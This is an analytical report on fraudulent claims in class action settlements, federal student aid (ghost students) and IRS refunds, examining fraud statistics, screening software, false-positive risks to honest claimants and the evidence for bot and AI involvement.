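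Epiq could not set the payments until it knew how much of the $3.5 million would remain after costs. Levine assumes that $2.5 million to $3 million would remain, which may be too high. If the lawyers received a third of the fund, $2.33 million would be left, and mailing 842,583 postcards and reviewing the claims would reduce that further. The table therefore adds a lower figure and gives each claim an equal share. Levine divides the money by seat, which would give people who claimed two seats more and everyone else less.

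| Claims paid | $2 million left | $2.5 million left | $3 million left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,785 | $26.39 | $32.99 | $39.59 |
| 239,606 | $8.35 | $10.43 | $12.52 |
| 733,298 | $2.73 | $3.41 | $4.09 |

Evenflo pays $3.5 million in cash in every row of the table. With $2.5 million left for claimants, paying all 239,606 claims that Epiq first counted as valid would have sent about $1.7 million to claims it had rejected three weeks later. Paying every claim filed would have sent more than $2.2 million to claims that Epiq did not count as valid. Honest buyers also pay for the screening, because the administrator's costs come out of the fund. Each extra $100,000 that Epiq spends on review reduces the payment to each of the 75,785 remaining claimants by $1.32.

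Evenflo still had some reason to care about false claims. Each valid claim also earns a $25 credit towards Evenflo products, or two credits for two seats, and there is no overall cap on credits, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2025). At one credit per claim, 75,785 claims would cost up to $1.9 million in credits and 733,298 would cost up to $18.3 million. The real cost would be lower, since the credits work only on Evenflo's website and many people will never use them. In this respect the settlement works like Artsana's.

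A fixed fund also limits the total that fraudsters can take. Each additional false claim reduces the value of all the others, whereas a false claim against Artsana was worth $25 no matter how many people filed. The prospect of smaller payments did not deter the people who filed against Evenflo, perhaps because filers cannot see how many others are filing.

### Honest buyers among the refused

Epiq refused 657,513 claims against Evenflo, and nobody outside the process can tell how many came from real buyers. If 1% of the refused claims were honest, Epiq turned away about 6,600 buyers. At 5%, the number would be nearly 33,000, almost as many as the known buyers it accepted.

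The three-indicator rule could have produced either result. Suppose each of the 30 indicators wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, independently of the others. About 2% of honest claims would then show three or more indicators and fail. If each indicator wrongly flags 5%, about 19% would fail. Real indicators overlap, so these percentages are only illustrative, but a modest drop in the indicators' accuracy can shut out many more honest people.

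The number of buyers does not settle the question either, because the answer also depends on their filing rate. If two million buyers received no direct notice and filed at the known buyers' rate of 3.6%, they would have filed about 72,500 claims, and Epiq would have refused at least 32,000 of them. At half that rate, they would have filed about 36,000, and the 40,432 accepted web claims could include all of those plus a few thousand false ones.

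Epiq may already have the data for a better estimate. According to Chalos and colleagues, it tested every claim against the 30 indicators, which would include claims from the known buyers. The share of known buyers whose claims had three or more indicators would give a rough false positive rate for the rule. This estimate would be imperfect because people using a one-click link enter less information that could look suspicious, but it would still be useful. The figure does not appear in the lawyers' memorandum to the judge or in Levine's account.

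The same uncertainty applies to Artsana, although there were far fewer possible honest buyers. At most 875,000 claims could have been valid and about 100,000 passed review, so the reviewers could have refused at most several hundred thousand honest claims, and probably refused far fewer.

In both settlements, the people funding the payments gained nothing from finding these buyers. Each refusal saved Artsana at least $25. In the Evenflo case, each refusal increased the other claimants' shares, so those claimants had no reason to complain. The class's lawyers and the judge are supposed to protect the refused buyers, but they depend on the administrator's reports.

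A buyer whose claim is refused also loses the right to sue the company over its marketing. Class members could keep that right only by opting out by September 7, 2023 for Artsana, according to Top Class Actions (2023), or by October 10, 2025 for Evenflo. Both deadlines passed before the administrators had finished judging the claims. The Evenflo settlement still allows buyers to sue over injuries or deaths.

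## Counting and filtering false settlement claims

The two booster seat settlements together drew about 9.7 million claims, and the administrators rejected roughly 98% of them. The main evidence on how common false claims are comes from Digital Disbursements, a company that pays settlement money into claimants' bank accounts and digital wallets. The company, owned by Western Alliance Bank, also sells a service that screens out false claims, so it gains business when lawyers and judges worry about fraud.

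The latest figures are in Western Alliance Bank's *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025), which covers 1,155 cases and 28 claims administrators. The averages and totals below are calculated from the bank's numbers.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases for the company | 80 | 175 | 323 | 558 |
| Submitted claims with significant signs of fraud | 421,584 | 1,970,381 | 80,879,604 | 48,348,541 |
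| Average per new case | 5,300 | 11,300 | 250,000 | 87,000 |
| Attempts blocked before submission | none | none | 26,048,580 | 723,251,909 |
| Submitted and blocked together | 421,584 | 1,970,381 | 106,928,184 | 771,600,450 |

Lawyers often quote the rise of more than 19,000% between 2021 and 2023, sometimes incorrectly. Jones Day's *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk* (2024) attributes the 80 million claims to one claims administrator and calls them all fraudulent. According to Western Alliance Bank's *Class Action and Mass Tort Settlements See 19,000% Explosion* (2024), the number comes from cases run by 24 administrators and counts claims that looked suspicious. The bank also advertised the figure in the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers.

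The company's growth explains little of the increase, since the average per case rose almost fiftyfold. But a few heavily attacked settlements probably account for much of that average. Don Beshada, a co-founder of ClaimScore, told Jones in 2024 that he had identified at least eight settlements hit by a similar wave of false claims since 2023.

### What counts as a sign of fraud

The bank does not define "significant" signs of fraud in its report, but it does give separate counts for several individual signs.

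| Claims with each sign | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout destination shared with another claim | 1,135,180 | 8,890,269 | 42,035,674 | 19,601,545 |
| Email domain less than three years old | 156,535 | 7,379,377 | 30,483,837 | 9,016,528 |
| Email domain registered abroad | 40,950 | 1,358,985 | 9,277,062 | 4,318,585 |

In 2022, 8.9 million claims shared a payout destination with another claim, over four times the number with "significant" signs of fraud. A shared destination was evidently not enough on its own for a claim to be counted in the smaller group. This is sensible, because family members share bank accounts and some settlements allow several claims per household. But the headline fraud figure therefore depends on a threshold that readers cannot check.

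The threshold also affects when the surge seems to have happened. From 2021 to 2022, the headline count rose less than fivefold, while the counts for the three signs rose eightfold, 47-fold and 33-fold. From 2022 to 2023, the headline count rose 41-fold, while the counts for the signs rose only four- to sevenfold. Bulk filers may have begun to show several signs at once in 2023, or the company may have changed how it counted. In either case, the surge was well under way in 2022.

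### The "first-ever decline" of 2024

The bank reported a "First-Ever Decline in Fraudulent Claims" for 2024. Submitted claims with significant signs of fraud fell by 40%, but there were still 24 times as many as in 2022.

Blocked attempts rose instead. The bank counts them separately because its screening stops them before the filer can submit the claim. When the two counts are added, the total rose roughly sevenfold, from about 107 million in 2023 to 772 million in 2024. The bank concedes in its report that "attempted fraud continues to increase".

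The publicity was less careful. Western Alliance Bank's press release *Fraudulent Settlement Claims Decline for the First Time* (2025) conflates the two series, saying that new technologies averted 723 million fraudulent claims, "a decline of more than 40%". American Banker's *Western Alliance co-created tech blocks class action fraud* suggests that fraudsters are making fewer attempts, which contradicts the bank's report.

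The sevenfold rise is also unreliable. The company launched an early version of its screening in June 2023 and used it in nearly all its cases in 2024, so it had far more opportunity to block attempts in the second year. A blocked filer can also try again, and each try may add to the count, whereas without screening the same false claim would have gone through and counted once.

Whether filers attempted more false claims in 2024 than in 2023 depends on how often they retried blocked ones. As a rough calculation, suppose they made an average of *r* attempts for each separate false claim that the screening blocked, with the same *r* in both years. The number of separate false claims, in millions, would be 80.9 + 26.0/*r* in 2023 and 48.3 + 723.3/*r* in 2024. The two are equal when *r* is about 21, so the number fell in 2024 if *r* was higher and rose if it was lower. A program could easily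 make 21 attempts in a minute, and the bank has not published a retry rate.

The better-supported finding is that fewer suspicious claims reached administrators in 2024. That saved them work and probably kept some money from fraudsters, but the savings are hard to estimate. According to American Banker, the company and ClaimScore say they prevented well over $100 million in fraudulent payouts in 2024 on an investment of under $100,000, a return of more than 99,900%. Their estimate seems to assume that administrators would have paid the blocked claims, but administrators were already refusing most false claims before the screening existed.

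The two companies blocked more than 100 million claims in the first case they screened together, which began in June 2024. American Banker reports that those claims would have taken more than $6 million and left claimants with an average of 6 cents each. The number of blocked claims is a poor measure of the money at risk, because they would mostly have split one sum among themselves.

The amount fraudsters take is unknown. Steve Weisbrot, the chief executive of Angeion Group, told Jones it was reasonable to think that they had taken millions of dollars in recent years, adding, "Someone is making money off of it, or it would stop."

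Newer data is scarce. In March 2026 the bank was still offering the 2025 report on its landing page, *Discover the Latest Insights and Trends in Digital Payments*. Tremendous, another payment company with a commercial interest in the subject, flagged 22.8% of claims in cases from 2024 and 2025 as high or medium risk, and estimated that $9.4 million was potentially affected. It describes the data as disbursements, so it may have looked mainly at claims that administrators had already approved. If so, the rate suggests either that many false claims get through or that the flags catch many honest people.

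### How software scores a claim

ClaimScore, whose software Angeion used on the Artsana claims, starts each claim with 1,000 points and deducts some for every criterion the claim fails, according to Legal Technology Hub's *ClaimScore*. Each of the more than 65 criteria has a fixed or sliding weight, depending on how strongly it correlates with false and with valid claims. The software combines these rules with a neural network, a type of program that learns patterns from past data. It recommends rejecting claims that score below 700.

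With invented weights, a claim might lose 150 points because its payout destination appears on other claims and 100 because its email domain is new. It would have 750 points and pass. Losing another 60 for a mismatched address would bring it to 690, and it would fail. The software does not recommend rejecting a claim over a single criterion unless the settlement agreement calls for it, so a couple who share a bank account should not fail for that alone.

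Adding up deductions can penalize a claimant several times for one harmless fact. Someone who has just moved may have an address that does not match any record, a new phone number and a bank account shared with a new partner. The neural network might correct for this, but outsiders cannot tell. ClaimScore does attach a code for each failed criterion, so the judge and lawyers can at least see why the software recommended rejecting a claim.

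ClaimScore describes its accuracy as "literally beyond humanly possible" in the Legal Technology Hub profile, which gives no error rates. Angeion Group's *Class Action Fraud Prevention* reports that the company's own system detected "over 99.9% of false claims during a distinct period" in one settlement.

A judge also needs to know the false positive rate, the share of honest claims that the system rejects, because a system that rejected every claim would catch 100% of the false ones. To measure that rate, someone has to check independently which claims were honest, for example by using purchase records. If the developers instead test the software against claims that earlier reviewers labelled as false, they measure how well it agrees with those reviewers. Any convincing false claim that the reviewers missed would count as honest in the test.

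### Grande Cosmetics

Grande Cosmetics was the defendant in the eyelash serum settlement mentioned earlier, which drew 6,526,866 claims. The plaintiff said the serum contained an ingredient that needed regulatory approval, and the company settled for a little over $6 million without admitting liability. Angeion and ClaimScore judged the claims, as they did in the Artsana case.

The judge who approved the settlement in July 2024 counted 120,232 valid claims (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Final Approval Order and Judgment*, 2024). The earlier count of about 110,000 dates from April, and Foley & Lardner's higher count apparently dates from March. If so, reviewers changed their minds about tens of thousands of claims in a few months. The order does not mention fraud or the number of claims filed.

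The final count of 120,232 claims is plausible. Lawyers for the class told the judge that the company had about a million affected customers, so about 12% of them would have filed. But reviewers could have reached that total while accepting some false claims and rejecting some valid ones.

The case also shows that an overall accuracy figure can mean little. If the reviewers were right about every claim, a program that rejected all 6.5 million would have been right 98.2% of the time without paying any valid claims.

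Administrators traditionally err on the side of paying. American Banker reports that Jeff Richardson, co-founder of Digital Disbursements, believes it is better to let in ten bad actors than to deny one legitimate class member. The bank said in 2024 that judges, lawyers and administrators were reconsidering this rule.

Taken literally, the rule means paying any group of similar-looking claims that contains at least one honest claim for every ten false ones. In the Federal Trade Commission's sample of older settlements, administrators typically approved about 13 claims for each one they refused, so they could pay almost any claim unless there was strong evidence against it. In Grande there were 53 refused claims for each accepted one. An administrator following the same rule there would have to refuse a claim unless evidence made it at least five times as likely to be honest as the average,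 which puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

### Altria and Juul

Buyers of Juul e-cigarettes said that the manufacturer, Juul Labs, and the tobacco company Altria had misled them about how addictive the products were. Juul Labs agreed to pay $255 million and Altria $45.5 million, each into a fixed fund. Epiq handled claims for both settlements through one website.

Epiq received more than 6 million claims during the Juul Labs claims period and another 8,104,614 during Altria's. According to Jones, Epiq told the court that about 80% of the 14 million were likely fraudulent. Judge William Orrick approved Altria's settlement in March 2024, while Epiq was still reviewing claims. In *Final Approval of the Altria Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he estimated that around 2 million claims were likely valid and ruled that the unfinished fraud review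 did not justify a delay. The judge in the Artsana case had stopped a settlement over the same problem. One likely reason for the difference is that Altria had paid into a fixed fund, while Artsana had to pay per claim.

Epiq eventually approved 843,451 claimants, according to Levine (2026), in *Juul $300 Million Settlement Second Payment*. That is about 6% of the claims filed and less than half the number the judge had expected. Either the early estimates of fraud were too low, or Epiq's later checks also removed honest buyers and duplicates. The number of customers does not show which explanation is right, because Juul Labs' direct sales records alone contained over 2 million names.

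Those later refusals greatly increased the average payment. The Express Tribune (2024) reports that $202 million was left after fees and taxes. Divided among 843,451 people, that is about $240 each, which matches the average payment Levine reports. Divided among 2 million, it would have been about $101 each, and among all 14.1 million claims about $14, less than the $15 minimum that Levine says every eligible claimant received.

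Class size is more useful for counting false claims when the class is small. Foley & Lardner describes a Wisconsin settlement that covered at most about 18,000 people and drew more than 780,000 claims. At least 762,000 of those must have been invalid if each person could claim only once.

### Who files the claims

People were filing settlement claims in bulk long before the current surge. In *Opperman v. Kong*, a 2017 California case, nearly 5,500 claims came from one internet address, and the filer was easy to spot. By 2018 Reuters had reported on scammers using bots to file false claims. Grande drew about 1,200 times as many claims as that one address produced. Some administrators told Jones they suspect filers now disguise their locations.

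Administrators and lawyers disagree about whether the filers are still using bots. According to JD Supra, Cameron Azari of Epiq said at a 2024 conference that "the onset of bot-filed, fraudulent claims" had come eight to ten months earlier. He said the bots were getting past CAPTCHAs. Jones Day's lawyers suspect bots operating from abroad. The experts in Jones's article thought people with stolen identities were replacing bots.

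The volume of blocked attempts is the best evidence of bots. The 723 million attempts in 2024 averaged about 23 a second. At five minutes each, making them by hand would have taken about 30,000 people working full time for a year, often for payments of a few cents. Programs very likely made most of these attempts.

It is harder to tell whether bots or people filed the claims that got through. At five minutes each, about 2,000 people working full time could have filed the 48 million suspicious claims of 2024 by hand. Digital Disbursements built its screening to stop the most obvious false claims, which probably include most of those filed by crude bots. Reviewers who see only the remaining claims would see a larger share filed by people, so Azari and Jones's experts could both be right about different claims.

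In the bank's report, ClaimScore attributed 67% of the fraud it identified in 2024 to invented people, 26% to synthetic identities, and 7% to people who filed repeatedly with variations on their own details. Stolen identities have no category of their own, which doesn't fit well with a shift towards them. However, software is most likely to miss claims that use a real person's details throughout, so they might not appear in these figures at all.

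Several writers attribute false claims to AI on less evidence, and none identifies a settlement in which investigators traced false claims to an AI system. Heller (2024) writes of "AI-powered fraud" in *Altria class action spotlights AI fraud and mitigation*, and he co-founded ClaimScore, which sells AI to detect it. LawNext reports that people use AI and other tools to generate scripts that change names and internet addresses, but programmers could write such scripts long before language models existed. FRT Services lists bots, "click farms" (rooms of paid people) and AI-assisted scammers together without giving the share of each. CPT Group warns of mass-produced claims and fabricated documents.

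The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. ChatGPT, the first language model that large numbers of people used, came out at the end of November 2022. By the end of that year, the number of claims with a new email domain had already grown 47-fold, and one month is unlikely to account for much of that growth. Jones Day, like Chiodo, points to the move from paper cheques to digital payments. That is a plausible cause, but it can't be tested with the bank's data, which covers only cases that offered digital payments.

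Requiring proof also seems to reduce false claims. Mass torts, in which many people claim for injuries from the same product or event, made up 132 of the company's 558 new cases in 2024 but only 51,170 of the 723 million blocked attempts. Claimants in these cases often need medical records and usually have a lawyer, but mass torts also attract fewer claims overall.

The bank's figures stop at the end of 2024, when AI agents that could use a web browser had only just come on the market. Filers may have turned to AI since then.

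## Student aid and the fake students who collect it

People who steal student aid register fake or stolen identities, called ghost students, at colleges to collect federal grants and loans. A senior US prosecutor says the thieves use AI at several stages, whereas investigators have not publicly traced false settlement claims to AI.

### How aid reaches a student

Students in the United States apply for federal aid with the Free Application for Federal Student Aid (FAFSA), on which they list the colleges they might attend. The Department of Education processes the form and sends each college a record of the aid the student could get. Most of this aid is loans and Pell Grants, the main federal grant for students from poorer families.

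The college then certifies that the student qualifies, and the department advances the money based on that certification. The college deducts tuition and fees and refunds the rest to the student for rent, food and books. Fraudsters want this refund, which can be a large part of the aid at community colleges because these public two-year colleges charge little.

A college has to repay the aid if the student turns out to be fake. Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026), a set of answers from the office that runs the programmes, applies this rule even when the college had no warning sign. Like the defendant in a per-claim settlement, the college therefore owes more for each fake student it misses. It can owe money even for a student whom the Education Department's own screening let through.

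### What a ghost student has to do

A ghost student takes weeks to maintain, unlike a false settlement claim, which is complete once someone submits the form. The fraudster has to get a person's details, open a federal student aid account in that name, apply to a college, file the FAFSA, register for classes and then look like a student until the college releases the money. Blake (2026) reports in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* that the details can include a Social Security number, a date of birth and even the person's high school, and that fraudsters sometimes buy them. According to TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026), the usual victims went straight to work after finishing high school, so the Education Department has no college record to compare with the application.

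According to Money Talks News' *'Operation Ghostbusters'* (2026), Colin McDonald, an assistant attorney general in the Justice Department, said at a press conference on October 29, 2026 that perpetrators use AI to fill out applications and complete coursework. Some also make it look to the college as if a real student is present in an online classroom.

This is better evidence of AI use than anything from class action settlements, because federal investigators can seize computers and question suspects. Still, no court had yet tested the charges McDonald announced, and no one has published a count of the ghost students who used AI for any of these steps.

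People do some of this work too. The Kenyan news site Mwakilishi reports that fraudsters paid Kenyan academic writers small fees to attend online classes and complete assignments for fake students. The fraud also predates capable AI. Prosecutors charged two people from Louisiana with using four stolen identities in 2015 to get federal aid through Northern Virginia Community College and other schools, according to *Community Colleges Targeted in Financial Aid Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia.

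Blake writes that automated systems can submit an application in seconds, while a person might need 20 to 30 minutes. The time saved probably matters less than it seems, because an organised group could do the work by hand. The Education Department has flagged about 831,000 student aid accounts as suspect. At one 25-minute application per account, the work would take about 346,000 hours, or roughly 35 people working full time for five years.

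Coursework is harder to automate with a fixed script, which can't answer a question about the week's reading. Before language models, a fraudster had to do the work, pay someone else to do it or hope the college didn't check. AI therefore probably makes the most difference after enrolment, when a fake student has to appear to be taking part in the course.

### California's applications and the department's $90 million

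According to ABC News figures that Blake cites, 31.4% of applications to California's 116 community colleges in 2024 were fraudulent. The state's community college system lost about $3 million in state funding and $10 million in federal funding as a result. McDonald says more cautiously that the colleges had "reportedly flagged" nearly a third of applications. Flagged applications are not necessarily fraudulent, and the 31.4% figure is given without an error rate.

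The losses are small next to the number of applications. TechSpot describes one person who received more than $1 million linked to over 300 fake student accounts, about $3,300 each. At that rate, California's $13 million would have paid for roughly 4,000 ghost students. Most of the false applications must have failed at a later step, either because a college caught them or because nobody took them further.

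The U.S. Department of Education found that it had wrongly paid out nearly $90 million nationally, according to its 2025 press release *Prevents More Than $1 Billion in Federal Student Aid Fraud*. More than $30 million of that went to dead people and more than $40 million to "companies using bots disguised as fake students". The $40 million is the only sum the department has publicly attributed to automated ghost students. In the press release, the department doesn't explain how it recognised the bots or over how many years it made the payments.

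It also doesn't explain the remaining $20 million or less. Some of that money may have gone to real students, since the department later listed more than $10 million in overpayments related to the lifetime limit on Pell Grants. Ghost students may therefore account for considerably less than $90 million.

### The October 2026 charges

At the same press conference, the Justice Department announced charges against five people in Nebraska, Virginia and New Jersey. They were the first charges in Operation Ghostbusters, a national investigation by the FBI and the Education Department's inspector general. The Justice Department also seized more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency linked to a network of Kenyan nationals, which it described as its first international seizure of the kind in Kenya, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

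The inspector general's office found the scheme through unusual patterns in student aid data, and the FBI then traced the money to bank accounts and crypto wallets. Prosecutors say one defendant used accounts at several financial institutions to receive more than 700 fraudulent refunds totaling about $1.44 million, or roughly $2,000 each. If those refunds came from many colleges, no single college would have seen more than a few of them. Hundreds of students sharing a payout destination is a strong sign of fraud, but only someone who can compare payments across colleges will notice it.

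The scheme also relied on people in the United States. According to TechSpot, dozens of Americans opened accounts to receive the money and pass it on. Automation does little to remove this step, which leaves records that investigators can follow.

Federal prosecutors in Virginia have sent about 50 referrals to 26 FBI field offices. McDonald counted 40 open cases in October, and Blake reported 47 investigations a month later. McClallen (2026) reports in *Operation Ghostbusters* that Kenyan police arrested five people in early December over the alleged theft of $1.8 million in aid. The police seized more than 30 digital devices, three vehicles and $16,000 in cash. The devices could help show how much of the work AI did.

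### Why the loss figures range so widely

Officials and newspapers have given at least five figures for the money lost, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $32 million | Losses the FBI has identified so far |
| Nearly $90 million | Aid the Education Department found it had wrongly paid, including money to dead people |
| About $130 million | Loss if every one of the roughly 831,000 suspect accounts is a ghost student |
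| More than $200 million | Suspected losses in newspaper reports on the network linked to Kenya |
| Several hundred million dollars | What investigators think the fraud may have cost since at least 2021 |

The $130 million is an upper limit for one list of accounts. The Education Department called the accounts "potentially fraudulent", and the Justice Department estimated the loss on the assumption that all of them were. Blake's article a month later omits both qualifications, reporting that an FBI official was aware of 830,000 "fraudulent" accounts and of more than $130 million that "has been stolen". WBAP's *DOJ Flags Nearly 831,000 Student Aid IDs* (2026) calls the accounts flagged, which is closer to the original wording.

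The $130 million averages about $156 across the 831,000 accounts, far less than a single refund in the cases above. If each paid account received $2,000 to $3,300, the money would have gone to between 39,000 and 65,000 accounts, or 5% to 8% of the list. The rest presumably collected nothing. Some may belong to real students, and others to fraudsters who gave up or had not yet applied for aid.

McDonald's "several hundred million" covers a longer period and includes fraud that investigators suspect but have not found, so it does not contradict the smaller figure of $130 million. The basis for the $200 million is unclear. Both allAfrica and The Rio Times' *US Targets Kenya Ring in US$200M Aid Fraud* (2026) use the figure in headlines about the Kenyan network, although McDonald's estimate was for the whole fraud.

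The FBI's $32 million is the best-supported figure, but it is certainly too low, since the bureau says the true total is "substantially higher". The seized cryptocurrency equals about 2% of that $32 million.

### Identity checks from June 2025 and April 2026

Before 2025, colleges had to check the identity of fewer than 1% of students, according to the department. In its press releases, which are political documents, the department blames the Biden administration for this, but it also reports that colleges had asked for help with fraud rings.

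The department ordered a national identity check in June 2025. Within a week it had found almost 150,000 suspect identities in current FAFSA forms and had alerted colleges. Who had to prove their identity is unclear. The December 2025 press release refers to "certain first-time student applicants", while the U.S. Department of Education's *Launches Comprehensive, Nationwide Federal Student Aid Fraud Prevention Effort*, released in April 2026, refers to each newly enrolled student. In either case, college staff had to see the student in person or on a video call.

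On April 26, 2026, the department moved the screening into the FAFSA. Software from a financial services firm now assesses each form as the applicant fills it in, according to Federal Student Aid's *Best Practices for Institutions to Prevent FAFSA Fraud* (2026). Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) sets out four levels of risk.

| Risk level | What the applicant must do | What happens to the form |
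|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | It goes through |
| Moderate | Nothing | It goes through, with a note that encourages the college to check |
| High | Show government ID and pass a live camera check | It goes through if the applicant passes; otherwise the department rejects it until a college confirms the student's identity |
| Highest | There is no online check | The department rejects it until a college confirms the student's identity |

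High-risk applicants have to use a phone or tablet for the camera check, though they can borrow one. They get a short time to fetch an ID from nearby and cannot pause the check and return later. Students abroad or in prison are not exempt, and few prisoners are likely to have access to a phone and an ID.

When the department rejects an applicant, a college must help only if it has already admitted or enrolled that person. This limit makes sense for a college that receives thousands of false applications, but honest students often file the FAFSA before any college has admitted them. If the department rejects them, they may have to wait for admission before anyone reviews their case.

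The department also ran the new screening once over the 2026–27 forms it already had, and selected about 300,000 for verification. Because those applicants had already submitted their forms, they could not use the camera check and had to complete verification through their colleges. The department put them in a verification group that requires checks of finances as well as identity. Federal Student Aid attributes this to a technical limitation of its systems. Colleges do not have to recheck income data that came directly from the tax authorities, so the extra work may be small for many students.

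### The claim of $1 billion prevented

The department announced in December 2025 that it had prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud since January, but did not explain how it counted. In the April 2026 press release, it credited the identity checks with more than $1 billion in savings and forecast over $1 billion for that year's FAFSA cycle. The figure for past savings had not visibly changed after four more months of checks, so it is probably a single estimate rather than a running count.

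An estimate of prevented losses depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the department multiplied the number of blocked applicants by the aid each could have received, it assumed that all of them would have been admitted, kept posing as students and collected the full amount. To reach $1 billion, the 150,000 suspect identities from the first week would each have had to collect about $6,700, close to the maximum annual Pell Grant of $7,395. But the 831,000 suspect accounts collected no more than about $156 each on average.

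Past losses also make the claim look high. If ghost students had taken $500 million since 2021, towards the upper end of what McDonald suggested, that would be about $100 million a year. Preventing $1 billion in eleven months would mean that fraud was about to run at roughly eleven times that rate. Fraud may well have been growing fast, and some of it surely went undetected, but the department has not shown growth on that scale.

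Some of the savings may also be past losses that the department relabeled. In December the department said it had paid more than $30 million to dead people. In April it said it had saved more than $30 million by no longer paying them. If this is the same money, the department assumed that it would otherwise have lost the full amount again.

The checks very probably stopped a good deal of fraud, because a fraudster with a purchased Social Security number and no matching ID has a harder time on a video call than on a web form. But the $1 billion is best understood as the aid that blocked applicants might have requested, not the amount thieves would otherwise have received.

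### How many flagged applicants were honest

The $1 billion may include aid that honest students gave up. Someone who fails to finish an identity check because they have no passport or driving licence, or never saw the college's email, looks the same in the data as a fraudster who abandons the check. If a tenth of the total was honest students' aid, at $6,700 each, about 15,000 of them would have lost aid, and the department would have counted their $100 million as savings.

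No public figure shows how many legitimate students the screening has caught. Federal Student Aid expected it to catch only "a small number of legitimate students" and suspected that the vast majority of rejected applications would be fraudulent, but it published that forecast on April 15, eleven days before the screening began. It also told colleges that they would not need to act on most rejected applications, so the department learns of a mistake only if the student contacts a college and the college takes up the case.

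The department has data that would give a better answer. It uses separate codes for high-risk applicants who pass the camera check, fail it or don't finish it, and another code for rejected students whom a college clears. The number who passed plus the number colleges cleared would give a rough minimum for how many honest people were flagged. The number who didn't finish would be an upper limit on how many honest high-risk applicants gave up at the camera check.

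The screening has also gone wrong. The department has reprocessed applications because of a problem with its fraud evaluation, according to *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue* from NASFAA, the association of college aid officers. NASFAA's *ED Announces ISIR Reprocessing Related to FAFSA Fraud Detection Process* reports that the department also announced a reprocessing of student records related to the fraud detection process. It is unclear how many students either round affected, or whether the screening had flagged honest students or missed suspicious ones. Either kind of error can change a student's record and lead to more questions from the college.

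Aid officers have apparently found the system confusing too. The department published an FAQ explaining that it runs two separate identity confirmation processes, according to NASFAA's *ED Publishes FAQ Detailing Two Distinct Identity Confirmation Processes*.

### The No Aid for Ghost Students Act

The department introduced these checks on its own authority, so a later administration could drop them. The No Aid for Ghost Students Act, H.R. 7892, would require screening. Burgess Owens, a Republican from Utah, introduced the bill, and the House passed it on June 10, 2026, by 249 votes to 172.

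Under the bill, the department would have to review every FAFSA for reasonable suspicion of identity fraud, and alert the applicant and the listed colleges if it found any. The college would then have to verify the applicant in person or by live video before paying any aid. This could be slower than the current system, in which most high-risk applicants can prove their identity on a phone in one sitting. If the department could not count its automated camera check as live verification, the bill would return work to the college staff whom the April 2026 system was supposed to relieve.

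The bill was still before Congress at the end of November 2026. It will lapse if the Senate has not passed it when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### Harm to identity theft victims and other students

Victims of identity theft may not find out until a loan appears on their credit report or a lender demands payment. Blake describes Tony Rice, a 33-year-old cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin. Someone used his name to enrol in college and apply for about $10,000 in student loans. He said the loan started in December and he found out in January, and he expected missed payments to damage his credit by February.

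Rice discovered the loan within weeks. Someone who checks their credit less often could owe thousands of dollars for a course they never heard of, and would have to prove that they had not been a student. A victim who later applies for aid may also have to deal with the department's records of the fake student. The FBI's loss figures don't include this time and trouble.

Ghost students also take places from real ones. They have to register for classes to get paid, so they can fill up a popular course. California's losses imply roughly 4,000 paid ghost students, an average of about 35 at each of 116 colleges. Each would have held at least one place, and ghost students whom colleges caught after registration would have held additional places. Fraudsters probably concentrate on online courses, where the effect would be greater.

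Kevin Thompson, a financial adviser whom Blake quotes, does not expect the fraud to materially affect most students or their access to loans. Michael Ryan, who runs a personal finance website, told her that real students lose places in full classes and wait longer for aid because of the extra identity checks. Both could be right if the harm falls mainly on a minority of students, such as those at community colleges who need a particular class to graduate.

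## Refund claims on tax returns and retail purchases

Tax agencies and online shops judge refund claims on very different evidence. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can compare a tax return with its own files and with wage reports from employers. An online seller who gets a complaint about rotten fruit often has only the buyer's photograph. Chinese authorities have confirmed at least two recent cases in which buyers used AI to fake such photographs.

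### How the IRS holds a suspicious return

Most American employees have income tax withheld from their wages, and the IRS refunds any overpayment after they file a return the next year. A thief who files before the real taxpayer does, with invented wages or deductions, can claim a refund that nobody was owed. The average refund in the 2026 filing season was $3,275, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers.

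The IRS runs returns through automated filters before it pays. In the 2025 season it used 76 filters for identity theft, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. They look for features that false returns have in common. When a filter selects a return, the IRS normally holds the refund and takes these steps:

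1. It checks the return against other data, and releases it without contacting anyone if the data confirm the taxpayer.
2. If the data do not settle the matter, it sends a letter asking the taxpayer to prove their identity and confirm what the return says.
3. The taxpayer responds online, by phone, at an IRS office or by post.
4. If the taxpayer succeeds, the IRS processes the return. If they fail, or say that someone else filed it, the IRS stops processing and marks the account for identity theft.

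The IRS uses separate filters to detect false income and deductions. It compares the return with outside documents, mainly wage statements from employers. It can stop a return at this stage even if the taxpayer has just proved their identity, so an honest taxpayer may wait twice for the same refund.

### The 2016 attack on electronic filing PINs

In January 2016, identity thieves attacked an IRS web tool that issued electronic filing PINs, which taxpayers sometimes needed to file online. They used a bot and personal data stolen elsewhere to request PINs in other people's names. In a statement that February, the IRS (2016) reported that the attempts involved about 464,000 Social Security numbers. The bot got a PIN for 101,000 of them, or 22%.

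This is one of the clearest cases of automated filing in any refund or benefit system, because the payer, the IRS, identified the bot itself and counted what it did. It happened years before AI agents existed. The damage is less clear, because a PIN only helped someone file a return and the IRS did not report how many false returns followed. The IRS said it was writing to the people affected and marking their accounts to protect them.

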